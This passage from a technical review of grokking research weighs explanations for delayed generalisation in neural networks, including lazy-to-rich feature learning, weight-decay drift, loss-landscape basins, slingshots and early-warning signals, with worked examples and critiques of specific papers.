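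The comparison between circuits is the part of the theory that has held up best. With weight decay, the amount of training data helps determine which circuit a network keeps, and the ungrokking experiments are hard to explain otherwise. The claim that weight decay is what makes networks grok was too strong. Implicit regularisation is a plausible but unproven explanation for grokking without weight decay.

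The theory is weaker on timing, because it assumes that the generalising circuit develops slowly. Varma and colleagues leave open why it does, and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Tian's theory offers part of an answer, since its hidden layer gets a useful gradient only after the output layer has fitted the data. Prieto and colleagues made memorising harder by replacing each number's separate input with a random string of 14 bits, and training and test accuracy then rose together without any weight decay. The random strings contain no information about the circle, so the delay in this case depended on how easily the network could memorise.

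## Is the delay the time a network takes to learn new features?

Tian's theory begins with a stage in which the output layer fits the training data while the hidden features stay nearly random. Other researchers base their explanation of grokking on that stage. They call training lazy when a network fits its data with features that barely change, and rich when the features change to suit the task. On this account, a network memorises during lazy training and generalises during rich training, and the grokking delay is the time it takes to move from lazy to rich training.

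### How a network fits data with fixed features

For small changes to the starting weights $\theta_0$, a network's output is approximately linear in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how strongly each weight affects the output on input $x$. These numbers act as fixed features of $x$, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output. While the approximation holds, the network is a linear model with one feature per weight.

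With squared error and small steps, gradient descent changes the output on any input $x$ according to

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $K$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much correcting the network's output on one input also changes its output on another. In lazy training $K$ stays the same, so the network works like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

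A model with one weight shows what makes training lazy. Its output is $\alpha(w^2-1)$, where $w$ starts at 1, and the target is 1. The output's gradient is $2\alpha w$. If $\alpha = 1$, the weight has to grow to 1.41 to fit the target, which raises the gradient by 41%. If $\alpha = 100$, the weight only has to grow to 1.005, and the gradient changes by half a percent. With a large output scale, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Large starting weights have much the same effect.

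### Why lazy training might lead to grokking

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed three conditions for grokking. Early training must be lazy. The starting kernel must suit the task badly, so that the first fit fails on unseen examples. The amount of data must be intermediate, because the network can't generalise with too little and generalises easily with plenty. They developed the theory for a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent. As Pracher, de Jong and colleagues recount in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), they could also create or remove the delay in that task and in modular addition by changing how lazy the network was. The account resembles the race between embeddings and decoder, but it applies to all the features in a network.

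In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that early and late training can favour different solutions. Their networks start with large weights and train with small weight decay. One task is to learn a rule that depends on only a few of many inputs.

A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. It predicts $c_1x_1+c_2x_2$, where each coefficient is $c_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$ and every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same large value. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1$ and the only training example is $(2,1)$ with answer 2.

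While $u$ and $v$ are large, training is lazy and leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, $(0.8,\,0.4)$. For the new input $(1,3)$, this fit gives 2 instead of 1. Weight decay slowly shrinks $u$ and $v$. The squared weights that produce a coefficient $c$ must sum to at least $|c|$, so the model ends near the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, $(1,0)$, which is the true rule. If weight decay removes a fixed fraction of every weight at each step, the delay grows with the logarithm of the weights' starting size and is inversely proportional to that fraction.

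### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

Many kinds of network fail on modular addition at first, so a poor match between starting features and task can't be an accident of one design. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues trace the mismatch to a symmetry. The network receives arbitrary symbols, and its random starting weights don't distinguish one symbol from another. The ordinary addition table is therefore exactly as hard to learn as one with its symbols shuffled.

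A kernel method that did well on addition would have to do equally well, on average, on all the shuffled tables. But its predictions are always weighted sums of $n$ fixed functions, one $K(x,x_i)$ for each training example $x_i$. Weighted sums of a small set of functions can't approximate so many unrelated tables.

The resulting theorem covers every kernel method with this symmetry. If such a method trains on fewer than $Cp^2$ pairs, for some constant $C$, its expected squared error is at least half that of a model that gives every answer a score of zero. A wide enough network can still fit the training pairs perfectly in the same regime, so it memorises without generalising. The theorem does not apply to recursive feature machines, because they adjust their kernel to the data.

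Networks that leave the lazy regime can generalise from a smaller share of the table as the modulus $p$ grows, in line with the $p^{5/3}$ bound for large-margin solutions. In the experiments, networks generalised for moduli from 113 to 433 when trained on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs, which is 41% of the table for the smallest modulus and 26% for the largest.

The theorem concerns squared error, but a model can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy. The theorem also guarantees only that some constant $C$ exists, so it doesn't show whether 30% of the table modulo 113 is too little for a fixed kernel.

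The team also found that the kernel changed very little until the networks had fitted the training data, then changed a great deal, both in shallow networks and in a one-layer transformer. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, as expected under the lazy account, but the networks took longer to generalise. The delay disappeared because the networks memorised more slowly, so a shorter grokking delay doesn't necessarily mean faster generalisation.

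### Do the features really stay fixed?

How much a kernel seems to change depends on the measure used. Mohamadi and colleagues measured the total change, including growth in the kernel's size. If the kernel grows a lot late in training, an earlier rearrangement looks negligible by comparison. *Two Speeds of Learning* reports that Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in Generalization Match Delayed Changes in Representational Geometry*, used a measure that ignores overall size and found substantial change before their networks generalised.

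*Two Speeds of Learning* rejects a strict reading of the lazy account, in which feature learning starts only when test accuracy rises. The paper treats the last layer as a readout and everything before it as an encoder. Since the encoder's features improve gradually throughout training, the paper proposes that the readout learns faster and fits the training examples before those features are good enough to generalize.

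The evidence about the readout comes from a score of how well the hidden features line up with the right answers. Under simplifying assumptions, the score is proportional to how fast a fresh readout would initially reduce its error. The score was higher on training examples than on test examples. This gap was usually widest after the network had fitted its training data and before it began to generalise, and then it shrank.

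This fits the proposal, but the score depends only on the hidden features. A higher score on training examples therefore means that the encoder has memorised something too, so the fast readout and the slow encoder are less separate than the paper suggests. The control runs, which didn't grok, had a smaller difference, but several of their settings were changed at once. For the shallow network on modular addition, the output scale was 200 times smaller, the learning rate 20 times higher and the training set larger.

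Singh, Misra and Orvieto found in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) that output scale is also a poor control for laziness in transformers. With squared error and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by $\alpha$ makes the gradient roughly $\alpha^2$ times larger, so researchers divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to compensate. Adam does not need this correction because it already rescales its gradients. With $\alpha = 10$, applying the correction to Adam makes its steps 100 times smaller. It also makes weight decay 100 times weaker, because standard software multiplies the decay by the learning rate.

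With the learning-rate correction, a larger output scale delayed generalisation on addition modulo 113, as the lazy account predicts, but when Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, it made generalisation happen earlier. In this setting, the apparent effect of laziness came from smaller steps and weaker decay. This objection doesn't apply to the original polynomial experiments, which used plain gradient descent.

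The features in these transformers kept changing throughout training, although this would also happen in a network that memorises by altering its hidden layers. The delay also depended on how easily the hidden layer could memorise. During memorisation, rescaling that layer's inputs to length 1 raised the training loss sharply, so the network was relying on their lengths to tell examples apart. Singh and colleagues tried layer normalisation, which standardises the size of a layer's inputs, in different positions, and the network generalised fastest when it was placed just before the hidden layer. Placing it on the inputs that determine the attention weights stopped the network from generalising within 10,000 epochs.

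A kernel computed from trained weights can reveal which features the network has learned. Lin (2025) found in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the strongest patterns in such a kernel align with the Fourier features of a shallow modular-addition network. A later version of the paper extends the result to a one-layer transformer, whose frequencies depend on its random initialization, and reports interpretable features in a small pretrained language model. The method assumes that the final kernel describes the trained network well. According to *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK*, researchers have confirmed this in some cases but don't know when it holds in general.

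In a network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues found that periodic patterns in the kernel sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off. The task-relevant features were therefore still developing long after the network had fitted its data, even if they had begun to change earlier.

### How long should feature learning take?

Pracher and colleagues turned the lazy-to-rich idea into a prediction about timing. Their theory covers networks trained with squared error and weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the decay strength.

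Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Suppose that the right answers contain some pattern, such as a wave of one frequency, and let $\Lambda$ be the kernel's strength along that pattern, meaning how readily the network can change its output in that direction. If the kernel stays fixed in a network with one hidden layer, the share of the pattern that remains as error is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda},$$

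with $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ in matching units. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a pattern of strength 2 keeps about 1% of its error, while one of strength 0.02 keeps half. The largest relative errors are in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

The leftover error then changes the kernel. If correcting a pattern also strengthens the kernel along it, which the theory assumes, the strength follows

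$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right),$$

where $y$ is the size of the pattern in the right answers and $a$ measures how strongly the error feeds back into the kernel. The factor $\lambda$ multiplies the whole right-hand side, so for weak decay the number of steps needed should be proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Halving either the learning rate or the decay should double the wait. Tian's theory has a similar logic, since weight decay also supplies the gradient for the hidden layer there. Neither mechanism explains grokking without weight decay, which Kumar and colleagues observed on modular addition.

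To test the prediction, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 shallow networks on addition modulo 23, covering 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Among the networks that generalised, the time when test accuracy began to rise followed the predicted scaling. The later part of the rise also followed it in a set of 1,890 transformers, although the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. The median transformer that grokked reached 80% test accuracy when $\eta\lambda$ times the number of steps was 0.92. By then, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to about 40% of their original size. Each set used only one random start and one division into training and test pairs, so the results show how the delay depends on the settings but not how much it varies between runs.

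The experiments are better evidence for the scaling than for the proposed cause. Pracher and colleagues also fitted the theory's formula to the boundary between shallow networks that grokked in time and those that didn't. In the fitted formula, the kernel strength needed for generalisation is only 0.03% above its value at the start of the slow stage. They caution that these numbers don't measure the real kernel, so a good fit to the boundary isn't evidence that the features grew substantially. They also note that models with fixed features show the same $1/(\eta\lambda)$ scaling.

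### Late generalisation without new features

Musat's two-weight model of addition is an example, because its inputs are just two numbers and it learns no features from them. As weight decay moves its weights along the line of perfect fits, the remaining distance shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, so halving that fraction doubles the wait. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that early fitting followed by late generalisation can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights.

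A linear classifier can generalise late even without weight decay, as Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan showed in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026). Their model predicts the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, where $b$ is a bias, and trains by plain gradient descent on the loss

$$\sum_i e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}, \qquad y_i=\pm1.$$

The best boundary passes through the origin, so the bias should have no effect. At first, all the training examples influence the bias, and it shifts towards predicting the larger class. Later, only the examples closest to the boundary matter. If most of them belong to one class, they keep the bias away from zero. The boundary's distance from the origin is $|b|/\lVert w\rVert$, and the weights $w$ keep growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. The boundary therefore moves back to the origin extremely slowly.

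The model has an exact solution in a small case. Take one-dimensional inputs, with nine positive training examples at $x=1$ and one negative example at $x=-1$. Start $w$ and $b$ at zero, and let $t$ be the number of steps times the step size. For small steps,

$$w+b = \log(1+18t), \qquad w-b=\log(1+2t).$$

Both quantities are positive as soon as training starts, so the model classifies all ten training examples correctly after one step. The bias approaches $\tfrac12\log 9\approx1.1$. On a test set with equal numbers of positive examples at 0.2 and negative examples at −0.2, the model classifies the positive examples correctly from the start, but the negative ones only when $b<0.2w$, which happens at $t\approx39$. With a step size of 0.002, test accuracy stays at 50% for nearly 20,000 steps and then jumps to 100%.

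The jump depends on where the test examples are. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, test accuracy is 60% after the first step, 90% after about 20,000 steps and 95% after about 5 million. The delay is still long, but accuracy does not plateau at chance. Vedantam and colleagues also examine both a shifted test set and one that matches the training distribution.

This case shows that a grokking delay requires neither feature learning nor large starting weights. A delay by itself, even one that scales as $1/(\eta\lambda)$, is therefore not evidence that the network was learning features during that time.

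No linear model of the separate symbols can solve modular addition, so the case doesn't show that features are unimportant in that task. Such a model scores each answer by adding one number for $a$ and another for $b$. For any two answers $c$ and $c'$, the pairs whose right answer is $c$ and the pairs whose right answer is $c'$ each use every value of $a$ once and every value of $b$ once. The score of $c$ minus the score of $c'$ therefore has the same total over both sets of pairs, but a correct model would need that total to be positive for the first set and negative for the second.

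To generalise in this setting, a network has to combine its inputs in a useful way, but that requirement doesn't determine the length of the delay. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, test accuracy is $\Phi(\theta/\lVert w\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\theta$ is the contribution of the useful feature and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the norm of the irrelevant weights. Even when the useful feature is at full strength, $\theta=1$, the norm has to fall below 0.61 for test accuracy to reach 95%. With 395 irrelevant features and 400 examples, the irrelevant weights adjust so slowly that the network learns the useful feature before it generalises.

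Pracher and colleagues have more direct evidence that features affect the timing in modular addition. They trained 40 pairs of networks modulo 97, with the same starting weights and training data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a separately trained network. Both then trained normally. On average, the networks given the penalty reached 50% test accuracy at about step 13,500, and the others at step 20,200. The target kernel contained information about how the answers relate to one another, so the penalty gave the networks part of the solution. Even with this help, they needed about two thirds of the usual time. The penalty may also have changed something other than the features.

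## How do loss-landscape explanations account for the delay?

Some researchers look for the cause of the delay in the loss landscape, because a model can generalise late without learning any new features. They describe the delay as a slow drift of the weights towards a region where the test loss is low. This description fits any network, whatever it computes, so it may explain when a network generalises without explaining what it has learned.

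### Networks that start with large weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues reduce the landscape to one dimension, the weight norm. For each norm $w$, they find the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss,

$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert=w} L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

and measure both losses there. Plotted against $w$, the training loss looks like an L: it is high for very small norms, then drops and stays low. The test loss looks like a U, because it is low only in a middle range.

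A network that starts above the middle range can fit its training data without moving far. The training loss is flat there, so only weight decay still changes the norm, which shrinks at some rate $\gamma$. If the middle range begins at $w_c$ and the network starts at $w_0$, the wait is about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. If the weights shrink by 0.1% per step, a network that starts at twice the critical norm takes about 700 steps to reach it, and one that starts at four times the critical norm takes about 1,400.

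Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on ordinary data. They trained a network with enlarged starting weights on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and it generalised long after it had fitted those images. They also induced grokking on film reviews and molecules. Conversely, when they held the weight norm constant while a network learned addition modulo 113, the delay almost disappeared.

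These interventions are good evidence that a large starting norm can cause a delay. They don't show that every delay has this cause, since the networks trained by Gromov and by Prieto and colleagues generalised while their norms were rising. The L and U curves also include only one set of weights for each norm, so they can't show a network improving at a constant norm.

The curves show where good solutions lie but not what those solutions compute. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the dramatic jump in test accuracy on arithmetic tasks to representation learning. A network with mediocre features can still recognise many digits, but it does little better than chance on modular addition, so its accuracy there has much further to rise.

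### Drifting along the zero-loss manifold

The weight settings that fit the training data perfectly usually form a connected surface, the zero-loss manifold. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove what happens on it when weight decay $\lambda$ is very small and the steps are infinitesimal:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla F(\theta)-\lambda\theta,$$

where $F$ is the training loss. At first, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach the manifold. Then, over a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along it in the direction that lowers the norm fastest without leaving it.

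A model with two weights shows the slow phase. It predicts $w_1w_2x$ and has to output 1 when $x=1$, with loss $F=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The zero-loss manifold is the curve $w_1w_2=1$. Suppose the weights start on it at $(4,\tfrac14)$. They then follow

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=-(w_1w_2-1)w_2-\lambda w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=-(w_1w_2-1)w_1-\lambda w_2 .$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2w_1$ and the second by $2w_2$, then subtracting, cancels the loss terms:

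$$\frac{d}{dt}(w_1^2-w_2^2)=-2\lambda(w_1^2-w_2^2).$$

The difference of squares therefore shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, from about 15.9 at the start to 1 at $t=\ln(15.9)/(2\lambda)\approx1.4/\lambda$. The weights are then about $(1.27,\,0.79)$, and the norm has fallen from 4.0 to 1.5. The product stays within about $\lambda$ of 1 throughout, because any shortfall produces a gradient that pushes the product back toward 1.

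The loss can't move the weights along the curve, so only weight decay drives the drift. The loss gradient points in the direction $(w_2,w_1)$, at right angles to the curve's direction, $(w_1,-w_2)$. Musat proves that the same holds for smooth networks as they approach the zero-loss manifold, as long as they avoid its irregular points.

However, every point on this curve computes the same function, so the norm falls by more than half without changing any prediction. A drift towards smaller weights improves test accuracy only if predictions on unseen examples vary across the manifold and are more accurate where the norm is smaller. This was true of Musat's model trained on 1 + 1 = 2. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is only about optimisation and doesn't by itself imply any improvement on the test set.

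They give an example in which smaller weights do lead to the right answer. The model has to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half its entries. The full table is built from only three independent patterns, but the model writes it as a product of two matrices, which lets it use up to ten. By about time 1, the model had fitted the known entries using far more patterns than it needed. From about time 100, the strengths of all but three patterns began to fall towards zero, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the true table. Smaller weights help here because, for this model, a small weight norm favours tables with few patterns, like the true one.

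The theorem covers smooth models trained by regression, which usually uses squared error as its loss. It excludes classification with cross-entropy because, without weight decay, the weights of a network that separates the classes grow forever and never reach a manifold. Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. Gromov's networks are a counterexample, perhaps because their learning rate was large, while the theorem assumes infinitesimal steps.

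Musat connects the drift to what a network learns. In small networks trained on modular addition, the weight updates matched the predicted norm-reducing direction most closely during the period when the networks generalised. Musat then isolated the first layer, $\theta_1$, by assuming that the second layer, $\theta_2$, always adjusts at once to its best values. The first layer then moves downhill on

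$$R(\theta_1)=\min_{\theta_2}\Big[L(\theta_1,\theta_2)+\lambda\lVert\theta_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\theta_2\rVert^2\Big].$$

Simulating this movement reproduced both the late generalisation and the circles in the embeddings. This links the landscape explanation to the computation, because the drift towards a smaller norm builds the circles. The explanation also resembles the one based on a race between a fast decoder and slow embeddings, although real second layers don't adjust instantly.

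### Can norms predict the length of the delay?

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* turns the drift into a formula. Let $V_{\text{mem}}$ be the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training data and $V_{\text{post}}$ the squared norm after it has generalised. Up to a constant factor, the law is

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}},$$

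where $T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99%. The rate $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is at least the learning rate times the weight decay, $\eta\lambda$.

The paper tests the law on 293 runs, mostly of one-layer transformers. The best support comes from 49 runs on addition with seven different moduli, where the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The formula gets the direction of most changes right, but often not their size:

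| Change | Measured effect | Effect implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus from 53 to 127 | delay falls from 2,086 to 585 steps | falls from 1,679 to 1,004 steps |
| Weight decay 10 times stronger | delay falls about 12-fold | falls about 8.5-fold |
| Learning rate 20 times lower | time to generalise rises about 120-fold | rises 20-fold if the norms stay the same |
| Multiplication instead of addition, modulo 97 | delay is 3.5 times as long | about 1.1 times as long |

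The paper counts the learning-rate results as a confirmation because a straight line fits them with an $R^2$ of 0.92. But the same line gives negative times for the two highest learning rates.

The formula also fails to predict which runs will have longer delays. In ten runs with the same settings, the predicted and actual delays were almost uncorrelated. The average prediction was 1,251 steps and the average delay was 1,000, but the run with the highest prediction, 1,368, had one of the shortest delays, 800. These predictions rely on the final norm and on a shrinkage rate fitted to the run, so nobody could have made them in advance. A version meant for use when the network has just fitted its data had an average error of 34.6% over 60 runs.

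A network's weights can't shrink freely while it keeps fitting its data. In the addition runs, $\eta\lambda$ was 0.001, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.1% per step and their squared norm by 0.2%. The squared norm actually shrank by 0.14% per step. The paper compares this rate with 0.1% and concludes that the AdamW optimiser speeds up the shrinkage, but the correct comparison is with 0.2%, which means the squared norm shrank more slowly than it would under weight decay alone. Shrinkage is also slower in the two-weight model, where the norm takes $1.4/\lambda$ to fall from 4.0 to 1.5 if the weights stay on the curve, compared with $1.0/\lambda$ if they shrink freely.

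The optimiser must also be able to reach a solution with large weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with the same settings, weight decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had fitted anything, so grokking did not occur.

The formula contains only norms, so it doesn't identify what the network computes. The paper measures this separately, as the share of the output's energy outside the frequencies the finished networks use. In five runs, this share was about 12% before generalisation and 0.2% afterwards. So most of the energy was in the final frequencies before test accuracy rose, which fits the evidence from restricted loss that the Fourier circuit forms early.

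### Broad basins and singular learning theory

Weight norm is one way to rank solutions that fit the training data equally well. Another is the breadth of the basin around each solution, or how much the weights can vary before the loss rises. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, defines this breadth precisely.

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, for small $\varepsilon$,

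$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\varepsilon^{\mu}.$$

The exponent $\mu$ is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller $\mu$ means a broader basin. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, $\mu=\tfrac12$ and the loss is below 0.0001 when $w$ is within 0.01 of the minimum. With loss $w^4$, $\mu=\tfrac14$ and that range is ten times wider.

Directions that don't affect the loss also make a basin broader. An ordinary bowl in two weights has $\mu=1$, while a basin whose minimum is the curve $w_1w_2=1$ has $\mu=\tfrac12$, because the weights can move along the curve without changing the loss. Mathematicians call such basins degenerate, and neural networks have many of them because different weights can produce the same outputs.

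Bayesian learning gives every weight setting a probability based on the data. With $n$ examples, the total probability of a basin with average loss $L$ is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\mu}.$$

If two basins fit equally well and their coefficients are 10 and 20, then with $n = 1{,}000$ examples the broader one is about $10^{30}$ times as probable. A narrower basin can still be more probable if it fits better and there is enough data, because the factor for fit changes much faster with $n$ than the factor for breadth.

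Here $n$ is the number of examples, not training steps, so the theory predicts which basin is more probable but not when gradient descent will reach it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They propose that a network groks when it moves from a memorising basin with a high coefficient to a generalising basin with a lower one, and that the timing depends on the optimiser.

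They derive formulas for the coefficient in networks like Gromov's, with one hidden layer of $K$ neurons and squared activations. The coefficient is at most $pK/2$ for a network that memorises with a frozen hidden layer, and $K(3p-1)/2$ for a generic solution with learned features. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalising basin has the higher coefficient, whereas the explanation requires it to have the lower one.

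This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first formula lets only the output weights vary. Cullen and colleagues also treat the second formula's result as a reference value, which falls if the trained network uses fewer distinct neurons. With these settings, the network would have to use fewer than about 340 distinct neurons for that value to fall below 27,136. The formulas therefore don't establish that generalising basins are broader. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

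The main experiment trained 100 networks with those settings and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. On average, the coefficient peaked after the networks had fitted their data, then fell as validation accuracy rose. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path at first, but once accuracy had levelled off, the curvature rose while the coefficient continued to fall. A network can therefore become simpler, as measured by the coefficient, while its loss becomes more sharply curved.

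In other runs, the final coefficient grew in proportion to both $p$ and $K$, as the formula for learned features predicts. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network doesn't just contain the small network's solution plus redundant neurons. But the coefficient is a single number and can't identify the circuit, because very different computations could have equally broad basins.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, connect simplicity to the computation more directly. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the embeddings formed a ring and concentrated on a few Fourier frequencies, while the weights became much simpler, as measured by how patterned they were. By the end, bypassing the attention heads in the middle 16 layers hardly affected accuracy. The findings link simpler weights to Fourier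 features, but the study didn't measure simplicity with the local learning coefficient, so it supports the theory of broad basins only indirectly.

### Slingshots

If a network is trained without weight decay, something else must keep changing its weights after it has fitted the training data. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) proposed that instability in the Adam optimiser does this. They trained a transformer on modular division with no weight decay. It reached high training accuracy around step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

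In between, the network went through repeated cycles, called slingshots. The norm of its last layer grew quickly while the features in earlier layers hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the norm levelled off and the features changed rapidly. The curvature of the loss peaked at the switch between these two phases. Without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost only at the start of a slingshot.

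Thilak and colleagues suggest that Adam can't settle where the landscape is too sharp. For a simplified version of Adam on a bowl-shaped loss, the weights are certain to settle if the curvature is below $2\epsilon/\eta$, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in Adam's divisor and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the limit is only 0.00002. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ raises the limit to 0.02, which should make training more stable. In the experiments, this change removed the slingshots, and the network failed to generalise even after 500,000 steps.

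A simpler possible explanation for that result is that the network's weights had almost stopped changing. When a gradient has shrunk to $10^{-9}$, raising $\epsilon$ in this way makes Adam's step about 900 times smaller. The later evidence that rounding errors produce the spikes also weakens the case for slingshots as a cause of grokking. The cycles show when the features change, but not what the new features compute.

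### Early warnings from the landscape

If the shape of the landscape controls the delay, measuring that shape early in training might predict whether a network will generalise. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a sign in the first 400 training steps. They removed the slow trend from the training-loss curve and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, using different learning rates and weight decays for addition modulo 97. The settings with a distinctive level of early oscillation largely matched those with high validation accuracy at step 10,000.

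In one of their runs, the network fitted its training data before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a forecast at step 400 would have come some 6,600 steps before generalisation. But the method predicts whether a network will generalise, not when, and it also counts prompt generalisation as grokking. The learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the final accuracy, so the match between them might reflect little more than which settings work. The oscillations also carry no information about the circuit.

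Notsawo and colleagues also measured the curvature along the training path. It was usually large in the steepest direction and close to zero in the flattest. This is consistent with a steep-sided valley that has an almost level floor, where a network would bounce between the sides while moving slowly along the bottom.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses a different test of curvature. It takes two small batches of training data, $A$ and $B$, and compares the weights after a step on $A$ then $B$ with the weights after a step on $B$ then $A$:

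$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches. The order matters only if the first step changes the gradient for the second, which requires curvature. The paper calls $\mathcal D$ the commutator defect and counts a warning when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

Besides modular arithmetic, where warnings came 600 to 1,600 steps early, the paper covers two language-like tasks. In SCAN, the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Detected warnings came 800 to 112,000 steps early on SCAN and 200 to 65,000 steps early on Dyck, though one SCAN network generalised without any warning. At the slowest learning rates, the warning came with more than 95% of the run still to go.

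Such long lead times make the warning less useful for predicting when a network will generalise. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, the warning came at step 200 every time, but the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The paper also finds that slower runs have longer lead times, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on SCAN. This relationship is nearly automatic, since the lead time is the time to generalise minus the much shorter time to the warning.

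The defect also produces false alarms, as did the progress measures that Howe tested. In modular arithmetic, it grew 30- to 50-fold even in control networks that never generalised, well above the tenfold part of the threshold. A rise doesn't necessarily mean greater curvature, because $\mathcal D$ doubles if both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same.

The paper also tested direct changes to training. On SCAN, with added noise meant to increase the defect, the network generalised at about step 8,500, compared with steps 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs, but one large push kept it from generalising within the time allowed. On Dyck, a similar push roughly halved the delay before generalisation. In modular arithmetic, neither the noise nor the push had any effect. Removing the part of each gradient that lay outside the network's main directions of movement slowed generalisation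 on SCAN and Dyck, and prevented it in modular arithmetic.

The last result suggests that networks need to move in those other directions to generalise. It is weaker evidence that curvature itself matters, because removing part of the gradient would hamper most kinds of learning. It also doesn't show what networks learn by moving in those directions. In modular addition, they could be forming the Fourier circuit.

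## Which experiments can tell the explanations apart?

Several explanations predict a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, so observing one doesn't favour any of them. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derive this relationship from a shrinking weight norm. Pracher and colleagues derive it from slow feature learning, and Kim's *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives it from linear models with fixed features. Kim predicts a delay proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\beta$ is the momentum, the share of the previous step that the optimiser carries over into the next. The delay in modular addition also follows this formula.

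Measurements inside the network raise the same difficulty, because the norm, the Fourier features and the rank of the weight matrices (the number of independent directions each matrix uses) all change around the time the network generalises. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss drops just as the weights start to become low-rank, and suggests that weight decay makes networks generalise by lowering the rank. But a Fourier circuit needs only a few directions, so low rank may be its by-product. To find out which change causes generalisation, researchers have to alter one quantity and hold the others fixed.

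### Supplying right, wrong and random structure

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tried to control what structure a network builds. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, with an extra loss that sorted the training examples into groups. For example $i$ in a group with other members $P(i)$, the extra loss is

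$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_m/\tau}},$$

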